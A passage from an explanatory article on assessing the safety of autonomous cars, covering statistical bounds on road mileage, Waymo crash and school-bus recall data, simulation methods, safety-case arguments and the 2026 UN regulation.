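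Using the scores did not always help. A tracker that ignored them missed 21.7 per cent of objects, while the simple tracker missed 28.6 per cent and the best of the other trackers missed 20.4 per cent. That best tracker had a higher false alarm rate than the one that ignored the scores, 7.9 per cent against 4.8 per cent, and tolerated a smaller range of changes in image brightness. These results come from only 12 recorded landing scenarios.

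Both analyses treat each decision separately, so they leave out how an action changes what the system detects next. This is a serious gap for the city car, which slows down near a parked van partly to see more. It is therefore useful that the assessment catalogue *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) requires engineers to run real-world tests that deliberately trigger any response an uncertainty estimate can trigger. For Waymo's cars, such a test would have had to include hundreds of simultaneous requests for help.

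### One network or several contracts?

Engineers can represent the whole system in one Bayesian network. In *Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty*, Serban, Poll and Visser do this at design time to choose between two perception systems. Both systems find objects, label every pixel and estimate distances, but the three tasks share one base network in the first system and have separate ones in the second. Each variable in the Bayesian network has either "high" or "low" uncertainty, and most of the probabilities come from Cityscapes street scenes.

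When the images are certain to contain noise that affects distance estimation, separate networks are reportedly about 10 per cent less likely than the shared design to leave the planner with high uncertainty. The shared design does better when the probability that noise makes the distance estimate uncertain is above about 0.7.

The crossover at 0.7 depends on one entry in the published table for the shared design, which gives planning a 10 per cent chance of high uncertainty even when its input has low uncertainty. Recalculating with this entry gives 40 per cent for the shared design and 31 per cent for separate networks, and the separate networks do better at every noise level. The crossover appears only if the entry is zero, which also reduces the shared design's figure from 40 to 33 per cent. A joint model makes such comparisons possible, but a small mistake in one table can change which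 design looks better.

Each component can have its own *contract*, which states what it guarantees and under which assumptions. The detector's guarantees then become assumptions of the planner. Herd and colleagues favour contracts over a single network for the whole system, which is hard to build and maintain. If engineers retrain the detector, they can update its contract without redoing everything else. Existing safety methods combine components through simple descriptions of what each one does. Bencomo, Cabot and colleagues (2024) see an obstacle here because learned components often lack such a description. They suggest supplying one, such as a table of error rates for a detector that locates pedestrians.

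How well contracts combine depends on how the components are connected. They work well when the failure of any one component makes the system fail. If there are five such components and each fails in at most 0.1 per cent of cases, the system fails in at most 0.5 per cent, however the failures are related. Contracts alone provide hardly any benefit when two components back each other up. If a camera misses 3 per cent of pedestrians and a radar misses 5 per cent, both could miss the same person in up to 3 per cent of cases, which is no better than the camera alone. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.15 per cent, but this requires the misses to be independent, which neither contract can guarantee by itself.

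Separate contracts for each situation help if both sensors use the same list of situations. When both lists include dense traffic, the contracts give 0.69 per cent, the same as a joint model. It therefore makes sense to use contracts for most of the system and build small joint models where one component is supposed to catch another's errors. The contract must also state the conditions in which engineers measured its error rates. Patel and Jung's lidar thresholds could let through more wrong detections in a new condition, and a planner that receives only an error rate has no way to detect that the rate no longer applies.

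## How much can operating experience show?

Engineers can also put the finished car on the road and count its crashes. The count reflects the combined effect of the detector, the planner, the brakes and the traffic, so they don't have to work out how the errors combine. But serious crashes are rare, so the count takes a long time to become informative.

### 275 million miles

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the US. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, used the zero-failure bound to calculate how far driverless cars must travel without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that they are no worse:

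*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Claims about less serious outcomes require fewer miles, and more ambitious claims require more.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show "no worse", if none occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
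| Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles for an 80% chance of showing a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when RAND published these figures. Its successor Waymo reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At that pace of about 3.5 million miles a week, the fleet would have passed 275 million by the end of July 2026.

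This distance is enough only if nobody dies in a crash involving one of the cars. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. It counts whoever was at fault, because the national rate also ignores fault. At 200 million miles, a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average US driver would still have an 11 per cent chance of having had no deaths. A large improvement is easier to demonstrate than the 20 per cent improvement in the table. If the fleet's true death rate were 80 per cent below the national one, 580 million miles would give it an 87 per cent chance of showing that it is safer.

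The national rate is also a doubtful standard for a city taxi because it includes motorcycles, lorries and buses. It changes over time too, and Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

### A new release, a new city

In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, who accepts RAND's conclusion but points out that it assumes the system and its pattern of use don't change. The crash rate can vary from street to street, because an average is enough as long as the mix of streets, weather and traffic stays the same. A fleet that expands into new cities changes that mix.

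The operator also changes the software. Suppose each release stays in use for ten weeks and engineers restart the count with each one. At 3.5 million miles a week, a release accumulates 35 million miles, over which the national rates predict about 27 reported injuries and 0.4 deaths. That is enough mileage for a rough check on injuries but too little to show much about deaths. Every car also runs the same release, so one software mistake can cause several crashes, which violates the assumption that failures are independent.

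### What prior knowledge adds

RAND's calculation leaves out everything engineers knew about the car before it drove. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible crash rates, but engineers can rarely justify a whole distribution and may choose one that is too optimistic. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses *conservative Bayesian inference* instead. The engineers state only what they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with those statements.

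Suppose they are confident to degree *θ* that the death rate is at most *ε*, and want to show that it is at most *p*, which is higher. The least favourable prior puts the probability *θ* exactly at *ε*. It puts the rest just above *p*, where the car is too dangerous but hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After *n* miles without a death, Bayes' rule gives a confidence of at least

*θ* exp(−*εn*) / [*θ* exp(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*) exp(−*pn*)].

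Setting *p* to RAND's benchmark and requiring 95 per cent confidence gives the following distances.

| Prior confidence *θ* | Miles if *ε* is 1/100 of the benchmark | Miles if *ε* is half the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 943 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 540 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 137 million |

A strong prior reduces the distance to a quarter of RAND's figure, but a weak one increases it. Even in the best case, the driving only raises confidence from 90 to 95 per cent, so most of the argument rests on whatever made the engineers 90 per cent confident before any driving. A later study, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), accordingly says that prior knowledge helps substantially if the design allows strong expectations of safety before road testing. That condition is hard to meet for a car that depends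 on learned perception.

If a death occurred, the engineers would also have to state the lowest rate they consider achievable. Their claim allows a rate of practically zero, and under that prior a death could have come only from a car that is too dangerous.

### Fewer injuries than human drivers

Autonomous cars have already driven far enough for injury statistics to be informative. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons by Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo. In the first, which covered 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had a 55 per cent lower rate of police-reported crashes than human drivers and an 80 per cent lower rate of crashes with any reported injury. The second, from 2025, extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

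Insurance claims also suggest that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports a study of 25.3 million miles of driving in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Property damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for the overall driving population, and bodily injury claims were 92 per cent lower. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. By December 2025, Waymo claimed 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

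Percentages this high can be based on very few events. If the fleet had two injury claims over a distance in which human drivers would have had 25, the reduction is 92 per cent, but a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 71 to 99 per cent.

Such an interval leaves out the uncertainty in the human benchmark. Many human crashes go unreported, and researchers have to estimate how many. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, total injuries are about a third higher than reported injuries. If a benchmark included a correction of that size and no correction was needed, an 80 per cent reduction would shrink to 73 per cent. For there to be no reduction at all, the benchmark would have to be five times too high, which seems unlikely.

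*Where ADS Crashes Differ* checks the pattern without mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types in federal crash reports. If intersection crashes fall by a larger percentage than crashes overall, their share of the total must fall too. The comparison covers companies that don't publish their mileage, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less often than people do.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object to "safer than a human driver" as a sufficient test. Besides the difficulty of finding a like-for-like baseline, they warn that a lower total can hide a transfer of risk. A fleet that prevented 100 injuries to car occupants and caused 20 more to pedestrians would reduce injuries overall but leave pedestrians worse off. Waymo's figures suggest that this hasn't happened to pedestrians as a group, but they don't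 establish whether it has happened to smaller groups, such as children getting off a school bus.

### Twelve citations and no collisions

US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), the cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on while children were still getting on or off.

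Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. Its field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about a car in Atlanta. Waymo distributed a correction between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 police citations linked to this behaviour, but of no collisions.

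The fleet was covering about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The 12 citations over the nine weeks from mid-September to mid-November therefore amount to roughly one per 1.5 million miles. If violations were no more common than citations, a test drive of 100,000 miles would have had about a 6 per cent chance of encountering one. The problem appeared within days because the fleet drove so much. A test aimed at stopped school buses could have revealed it in far fewer miles, but only if someone had thought to repeat the test after a change to the prediction software.

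Crash statistics would not have revealed this gap, since no car hit anyone. The more than 100 million miles that Waymo had driven by July could not have revealed it either, because the behaviour appeared only with the August release. Engineers can still use some evidence from before an update if they can justify a claim about the change itself. Suppose they are 95 per cent confident that the old version was safe enough and 90 per cent confident that the new one is no worse. They can then be at least 85 per cent confident that the new one is safe enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work by Strigini and others on more refined arguments of this kind. The August release shows how hard it is to justify the claim that a new version is no worse, because a change in one part of the software altered how the car behaved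 in a situation the change was not meant to address.

### After the fix

CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district had counted 20 citations between the start of the school year and 1 December, the latest after Waymo had finished the update. On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports these findings as preliminary.

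The software correction could not have prevented this case, because the car had stopped and the error came from the person it asked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the correction. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a record without violations, because a citation requires someone to notice and report the car, and schools were on holiday for part of that time.

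The incident counts also lack a denominator. Twenty violations would be a rate of 10 per cent in 200 encounters with stopped buses, but only 0.1 per cent in 20,000. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA therefore asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. With that number, engineers could test a correction directly. By the zero-failure bound, 2,995 independent encounters without a violation would show a rate below 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

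### Counting what has been seen only once

School buses and flooded roads both exposed gaps in how Waymo's cars drove. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on higher-speed roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Engineers can estimate how often the fleet will encounter something new, even though they can't list the gaps that remain.

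The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of types seen exactly once, *N*₁, in a record of *N* events:

*P*(next event is of a new type) ≈ *N*₁ / *N*.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 4,000 unusual events, and 12 of them were each the only one of their type. The chance that the next event is of a new type is then about 12 / 4,000 = 0.3 per cent. To see why, imagine removing one event at random from the record. Its type would be missing from the other 3,999 only if it were one of those 12, which has a chance of 12 in 4,000.

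The estimate assumes that events are independent and that future events come from the same source as past ones, so it is not valid in a new city. It also depends on how finely engineers divide events into types. If they split "animal on the road" into deer, dogs and horses, more types will have occurred only once. The record leaves out events the car never noticed, and the estimate does not measure how dangerous a new type would be.

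### A tail too long to fix case by case

The same 0.3 per cent chance of meeting an unfamiliar type of event can arise in very different ways. The fleet may have yet to meet ten types, each with a probability of 0.03 per cent, or 3,000 types, each with a probability of one in a million. Suppose engineers record another 40,000 events and permanently fix every new type they find. If there are ten unseen types, they will almost certainly find them all. If there are 3,000, they will fix about 118, and the chance of meeting an unfamiliar one will fall only from 0.30 to 0.29 per cent.

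Philip Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that road traffic may resemble the second world, in which case a cycle of driving, failing and fixing can't make a car acceptably safe. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), he adds that many rare events are new combinations of ordinary things. A stop sign on a fixed post and one held by a construction worker look alike, but the car can move off after stopping at the first and has to wait at the second. He also doubts that retraining always fixes a known problem, citing a news report that a school district tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

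We still need data to determine how heavy the tail is. Engineers can track how quickly the share of new types falls as the record grows, and if it hardly falls, that would support Koopman's argument. His argument is weaker against measures that work for many types at once, such as a backup brake that stops for any solid object and so doesn't need separate fixes for ladders, sofas and cows. Koopman himself concluded in 2018 that cars must cope with novelty and detect when they encounter something unexpected.

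He observes that in practice companies rely on remote assistants for such cases. This works only if the car recognises that it needs help and the assistant understands the scene, has enough time and control to act, and answers correctly. The car in Austin recognised that it needed help, but the assistant gave the wrong answer.

### Simulating the rare cases

Simulation can produce dangerous situations much faster than real driving can. *TeraSim* (2025) simulated ordinary traffic around the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. In about 6,000 runs, the simulated car crashed once every 240 miles on average. The paper estimates that this is about 2,000 times the human rate.

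This figure applies only to the planner in simulated traffic. The simulator gave Autoware the true positions of all objects and the state of the traffic lights, so the result includes no detector errors. The human rate of 1.86 crashes per million miles is also close to RAND's figure for *reported* crashes. If the simulator counted every minor contact, the comparison exaggerates the gap between the software and human drivers. A system that crashes every 240 miles clearly has problems, but the factor of 2,000 does not reliably measure them.

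Ordinary simulation becomes slow when crashes are rare. *Importance sampling* speeds it up by making dangerous conditions more common and then correcting for the change. Each simulated run *x*ᵢ has a probability *f*(*x*ᵢ) in real traffic and a higher or lower probability *g*(*x*ᵢ) in the simulator. The estimated crash rate over *N* runs is

*P*(crash) ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) / *g*(*x*ᵢ),

summed over the runs that end in a crash.

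Suppose someone steps out in front of the car on 1 trip in 10,000, the car hits them 2 per cent of the time, and it has no other crashes. The true rate is two crashes per million trips, so ordinary simulation needs about 50 million trips to produce 100 crashes. If the simulator makes someone step out on every second trip, 10,000 trips produce about 100 crashes. Weighting each crash by 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 corrects for how much more often people step out in the simulator, and the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or two crashes per million trips.

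With 100 crashes, the standard error is about 10 per cent, but it covers only the randomness of the simulation. If people really step out on 3 trips in 10,000, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, and more runs won't reveal the mistake. Engineers can use fleet records to correct the frequencies of events that the fleet encounters regularly. For events it has never encountered, *f* is a guess, and anything missing from the simulator has a probability of zero there. The August release would have passed in a simulator without school buses, however many miles were simulated.

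## How does a safety case deal with the uncertainty that remains?

Tests, simulations and fleet records each support only part of the claim that the city car is safe enough. Before the car carries passengers, its developers have to combine this evidence in a *safety case* and convince someone else, such as a regulator, that the remaining uncertainty is tolerable. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a body of evidence with a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. Standards or regulations already require one for nuclear plants, medical devices and air traffic control.

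### A small argument

Suppose the developers want to show that the car's pedestrian detector is safe enough. With invented figures, the argument could look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Late detections do not create an unreasonable risk to pedestrians |
| Context | Mapped urban streets, up to 50 km/h, light rain at most, daylight or early dusk |
| Claim A | The risk is acceptable if at most 1 per cent of detections are late, because a separate brake covers most of those |
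| Claim B | At most 1 per cent of detections are late |
| Evidence for B | 299 independent test encounters with no late detection |
| Claim C | The test encounters represent those the car will have in use |
| Evidence for C | A comparison of the tests with weather and traffic records |

The step from A, B and C to the main claim is the *inference*. Real safety cases have many more claims, and engineers often draw them in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram format that links each claim to its context, assumptions and evidence. They also reuse arguments from earlier projects, which saves work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous if an argument doesn't suit the new system. To reduce the danger, they recommend explicit argument patterns, templates that keep the structure of a good argument and leave blanks for each system's details.

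Their example of a road-sign detector shows how a claim like A can fail. The detector may recognise a sign correctly but misjudge its location. If the sign applies only to vehicles leaving a motorway, the car could stop abruptly on the main carriageway. A requirement that limits only missed and misread signs would not cover this hazard, so the detector could still pass every test.

### Doubt about the car and doubt about the argument

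A perfect record in 299 encounters supports claim B, but claim C may still be false, for example because none of the tests took place in low sun. Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, call this second kind of doubt *assurance uncertainty*, a lack of confidence that the argument is complete and valid. More testing can reduce it and a flaw in the test data can increase it, even if the car does not change.

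Burton and Herd sort this doubt into four levels taken from the economist Sheila Dow. The examples in the last column apply her levels to the small argument.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance events, measured by their variance | Which pedestrian the detector will report late |
| 2 | The estimate, measured by a confidence interval | Whether the true rate is below 1 per cent after 299 tests |
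| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Whether the tests include enough rain and dusk |
| 4 | How the system and its surroundings work | Whether some condition that nobody listed affects the detector |

Statistical methods can deal with uncertainty at the first two levels. If the developers increase the number of clean encounters from 299 to 2,995, they can lower the limit in claim B from 1 to 0.1 per cent. But running ten times as many tests in the same conditions doesn't reduce the uncertainty at levels 3 and 4. Burton and Herd find that the gap between the estimated and the actual failure rate is especially sensitive to uncertainty at these two upper levels.

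They also grade how severe the uncertainty is at each level. It is *mild* if there is enough information for a precise judgement, *severe* if there is only enough for a partial one, and *ignorance* if there is too little for any. By their definition, an argument deserves high confidence if its uncertainty is only mild at all four levels. This is a demanding standard for a public road, because they also hold that reliable quantitative statements are no longer possible at level 4. They therefore advise restricting the conditions of use until the developers understand them well enough, and continuing to collect evidence afterwards.

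### Claim points and defeaters

Engineers need to know which parts of a safety argument are in doubt. Richard Hawkins and colleagues proposed in 2011 that a separate confidence argument should accompany the safety argument. The two connect at *assurance claim points*, the places where the safety argument asserts something without justifying it. The assertion can concern the context, a piece of evidence or an inference. At each point, the engineers give their reasons for believing the assertion, list its known weaknesses and explain why those weaknesses are tolerable.

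Burton and Herd apply this to a claim that out-of-distribution detection makes a pedestrian detector safer. The context is doubtful because nobody can define an unfamiliar input without a good definition of a familiar one. The evidence is doubtful because unfamiliar inputs are rare, so it is hard to measure how well the method works on them. The inference is doubtful because unfamiliar inputs may not cause most failures. The landing study by Dario and colleagues supports this last doubt, since the images their image-property monitor rejected were hardly more likely than others to produce a mistake.

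Sometimes the best way to deal with the remaining uncertainty is to change the safety claim. Burton and Herd suggest that developers could require the car to detect every obstacle, human or not. The argument would then no longer depend on a complete definition of "pedestrian", which nobody can supply. This would also have helped in Tempe, where Uber's software detected Elaine Herzberg but kept changing how it classified her.

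Engineers can record specific doubts as *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference might be wrong. Defeaters for the small argument could include:

- no test encounter took place with the sun in front of the camera (against claim C)
- the separate brake uses the same camera as the detector (against claim A)
- the developers have retrained the detector since the tests (against claim B)

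The developers can disprove a defeater, change the car or the claim, or accept the doubt openly. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) points out that a qualitative defeater either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged. Some researchers instead count how many defeaters the developers have eliminated. If the developers have eliminated two of the three above, the score is two out of three. This doesn't mean that the claim is 67 per cent likely to be true, because the last defeater may be the one that matters, and nobody knows how many are missing from the list.

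### How confident, in numbers?

Other researchers calculate confidence with Bayesian networks, belief functions or subjective logic. Suppose experts assume that claim A is true, treat their doubts about claims B and C as independent, and assign B and C the following support.

| | For | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim B | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Claim C | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A Bayesian network needs one probability for each claim, so the experts have to divide the undecided part between true and false. If they split it evenly, B has a probability of 0.975 and C of 0.80, and the probability that both are true is 0.975 × 0.80 = 0.78. Belief functions keep the undecided part separate and give a range for this probability, from 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 to 1 × 0.90 = 0.90. Subjective logic, with its usual rule for combining two claims and a base rate of 0.5 for each, gives a belief of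 0.74, a disbelief of 0.10 and an uncertainty of 0.16. Its expected probability is again 0.78.

The range and the three-part opinion are more informative than the single number because they show how much of the result depends on missing knowledge. But the two methods give different values for firm support, 0.665 and 0.74, from the same judgements, because the rule in subjective logic counts some of the undecided part as support.

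All three results also assume independence, which matters more the more claims an argument has. If 20 independent claims all have to be true and each has a probability of 95 per cent, the probability that all of them are true is 36 per cent. Without the assumption of independence, it could be anywhere from 0 to 95 per cent.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed such methods in 2017 and found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results. Proponents had usually presented an example in which their method gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway showed that the same methods could also give implausible ones, and concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

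A failure of this sort is easy to construct. Suppose a method averages the confidence in ten equally weighted pieces of evidence. If nine score 0.99 and the tenth, a test in the rain, scores 0 because nobody ran it, the average is still 0.89. A method that multiplies the scores gives 0, which is right if the rain test is indispensable but too low if other evidence can replace it. A defender of numerical methods can fairly reply that these are faults in particular formulas, and that experts who judge an argument without numbers can also overlook a missing test. Burton and Herd accept part of the criticism. They write that numerical methods depend on reliable inputs and are themselves subject to uncertainty and subjective judgement, and they conclude that a safety argument needs both qualitative and quantitative parts.

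Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby give a different answer in Assurance 2.0, their approach to writing and assessing such arguments. They hold that no single number can express confidence in a safety case. They first want the argument to be logically valid, so that the main claim must be true if all the supporting claims are. The developers then search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one. They also have to state the doubts that remain and explain why they accept them.

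Assurance 2.0 still uses probabilities, particularly to judge how much a piece of evidence is worth. A useful test is to compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. A detector with a late-detection rate of 0.1 per cent has a 74 per cent chance of 299 clean encounters in a row, while one with a rate of 1 per cent has only a 5 per cent chance. The record is therefore about 15 times as likely with the better detector. Ten clean encounters are only 1.1 times as likely, so they provide very little support for the claim.

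This approach seems sounder than a single score, because a strong result in one part of the argument can't mask a gap in another. Someone still has to judge whether the remaining doubts are small enough.

### Updating the argument on the road

A safety case can become invalid after the car enters service, as when Waymo's August 2025 release changed how its cars behaved near school buses. One way to detect this is to monitor individual claims using what UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls *safety performance indicators*. Each indicator is a measurement linked to a claim in the safety case, and a value beyond a set threshold counts against that claim. Indicators can record harm that has already occurred, such as the number of accidents, or give early warning, such as the number of low-confidence detections.

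Herd and Heinemann use early-warning indicators to update a numerical safety argument while the vehicle drives. Their example is a detector for traffic cones at motorway construction sites. In design-time tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 in the claim that it performs well enough. They then add some uncertainty because the test data may be flawed. At run time, a frame violates the indicator if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The method groups frames into windows of ten, adds each window's results to the earlier evidence, and then moves part of the belief to disbelief if there were any violations.

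The team tried this in the CARLA driving simulator. Belief fell when the detector missed cones and recovered slowly afterwards. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty shrank. A short night-time drive left more uncertainty because it supplied little evidence. The method responded in the intended direction, but the team did not check whether the resulting number was right by comparing it with the detector's later performance.

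The penalty is large. If we assume that the share of belief that moves equals the disbelief in the indicator for that window, and ignore the extra uncertainty, one frame with a violation in a window of ten lowers belief from 0.956 to 0.876. Adding the ten results to the earlier counts would change it by only 0.0002. After the penalty, belief would take about 4,400 frames without a violation to return to 0.956.

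Herd and Heinemann deliberately give up the usual Bayesian calculation so that the argument reacts promptly to signs of danger. The result also depends heavily on how the engineers group the frames. If 100 frames are split into ten successive windows of ten, with one violation in each window, belief falls to 0.41, but it falls only to 0.86 if the same frames form a single window.

The rule can also raise confidence after a violation, although any violation is supposed to reduce it. If a claim starts with a belief of 0.50 and an uncertainty of 0.50, a window with nine good frames and one bad one raises belief to 0.72, because the good frames outweigh the penalty. These examples suggest that the number is useful as an alarm but not as the probability that a claim is true. Herd and Heinemann propose using it to trigger extra human oversight or retraining, and only after a drop in confidence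 has lasted for some time.

On the road, a car can't count the cones its detector missed, because it doesn't have the true position of every cone as the simulator does. It could count low-confidence detections instead, but this would again leave out objects that the detector never reports. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent, but a dirty lens or a badly placed row of cones can affect many consecutive windows.

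### What the standards leave to the developer

ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality, requires developers to define acceptance criteria for each safety goal and to derive criteria for subsystems such as perception. As Burton and Herd explain, a criterion can be quantitative, such as an acceptable accident rate. The standard doesn't set the rate. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies similar ideas to artificial intelligence in road vehicles and calls for an argument that the learned component is safe enough for its purpose. It doesn't set a universal figure either.

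UL 4600 requires a safety case in which valid evidence, meaning evidence backed by objective data, supports every claim. It also requires indicators with thresholds but lets the developer set the thresholds.

AMLAS, the method that Paterson and colleagues developed at the University of York, gives the most detailed instructions for a single learned component. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Developers take their safety target from the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle. At each stage, they produce evidence and fit it into a ready-made argument pattern. If verification shows that the sign detector fails in certain conditions, they go back to revise the requirements and collect more data. AMLAS is mainly for components trained on labelled data before use, so it is less suitable for one that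 keeps learning on the road.

A single target error rate would not suit every system, because a rate that is harmless in a slow shuttle with a separate brake could be disastrous in a motorway lorry. But developers who set their own target can choose one they already know they can meet, so much depends on whether the reviewer is willing and able to challenge it.

Aviation leaves less room for this. Under European rules for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure should have a probability below about one in a billion per flight hour, and less serious failures may have higher probabilities. Engineers can therefore derive a component's target from the severity of its failure, as Pai did for the no-entry-sign warning. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that covers systems which assist people or work in a team with them, but not more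 autonomous systems. EASA wants the developer to define the component's operational design domain, to monitor whether inputs stay inside it, and to give a numerical limit on how much worse the component may perform on new data.

One simple limit of this kind comes from a standard inequality. For *n* independent test images from the conditions of use, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than

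√(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

with probability at most *δ*. For 10,000 images and *δ* = 0.05, this is 1.2 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 0.01 points would take about 150 million images, although a perfect record on 29,956 would already show that the error rate is below 0.01 per cent. The developer's choice of method therefore matters a great deal, and neither result holds if the images come from the wrong conditions.

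### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for driverless cars, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The forum voted twice because there are two treaties. According to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in the 1958 agreement, including EU countries and Japan, recognise one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition and lets each country decide whether to apply the rules.

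The version for the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation, provisionally number 185, takes effect at the end of that period unless more than one-fifth of them object, which would take 13 of the 62 members. The countries that voted in June were unanimous, so it will probably take effect at the end of January 2027.

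Under the draft UN rules described in Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers will have to submit a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. They must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and provide results from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Authorities will check whether the scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible, submit to independent audits, record safety data and report safety-relevant events after launch. The EU's existing rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already combine performance tests with documents from the manufacturer showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

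The draft that Sidley analysed contains no quantitative performance requirements. For example, it states that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but it sets no permitted collision rate. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative similarly said in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

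Two authorities could therefore judge the same evidence differently, and under the 1958 agreement the other countries would have to accept the more lenient approval. The guidance document meant to make their decisions more consistent was still a draft after the workshop in the spring, with a revised version due at a meeting in mid-September (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026). In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Sidley expects that the government will almost certainly not turn the UN text into law. No federal authority would then have to approve a safety case before a driverless car goes on sale there.
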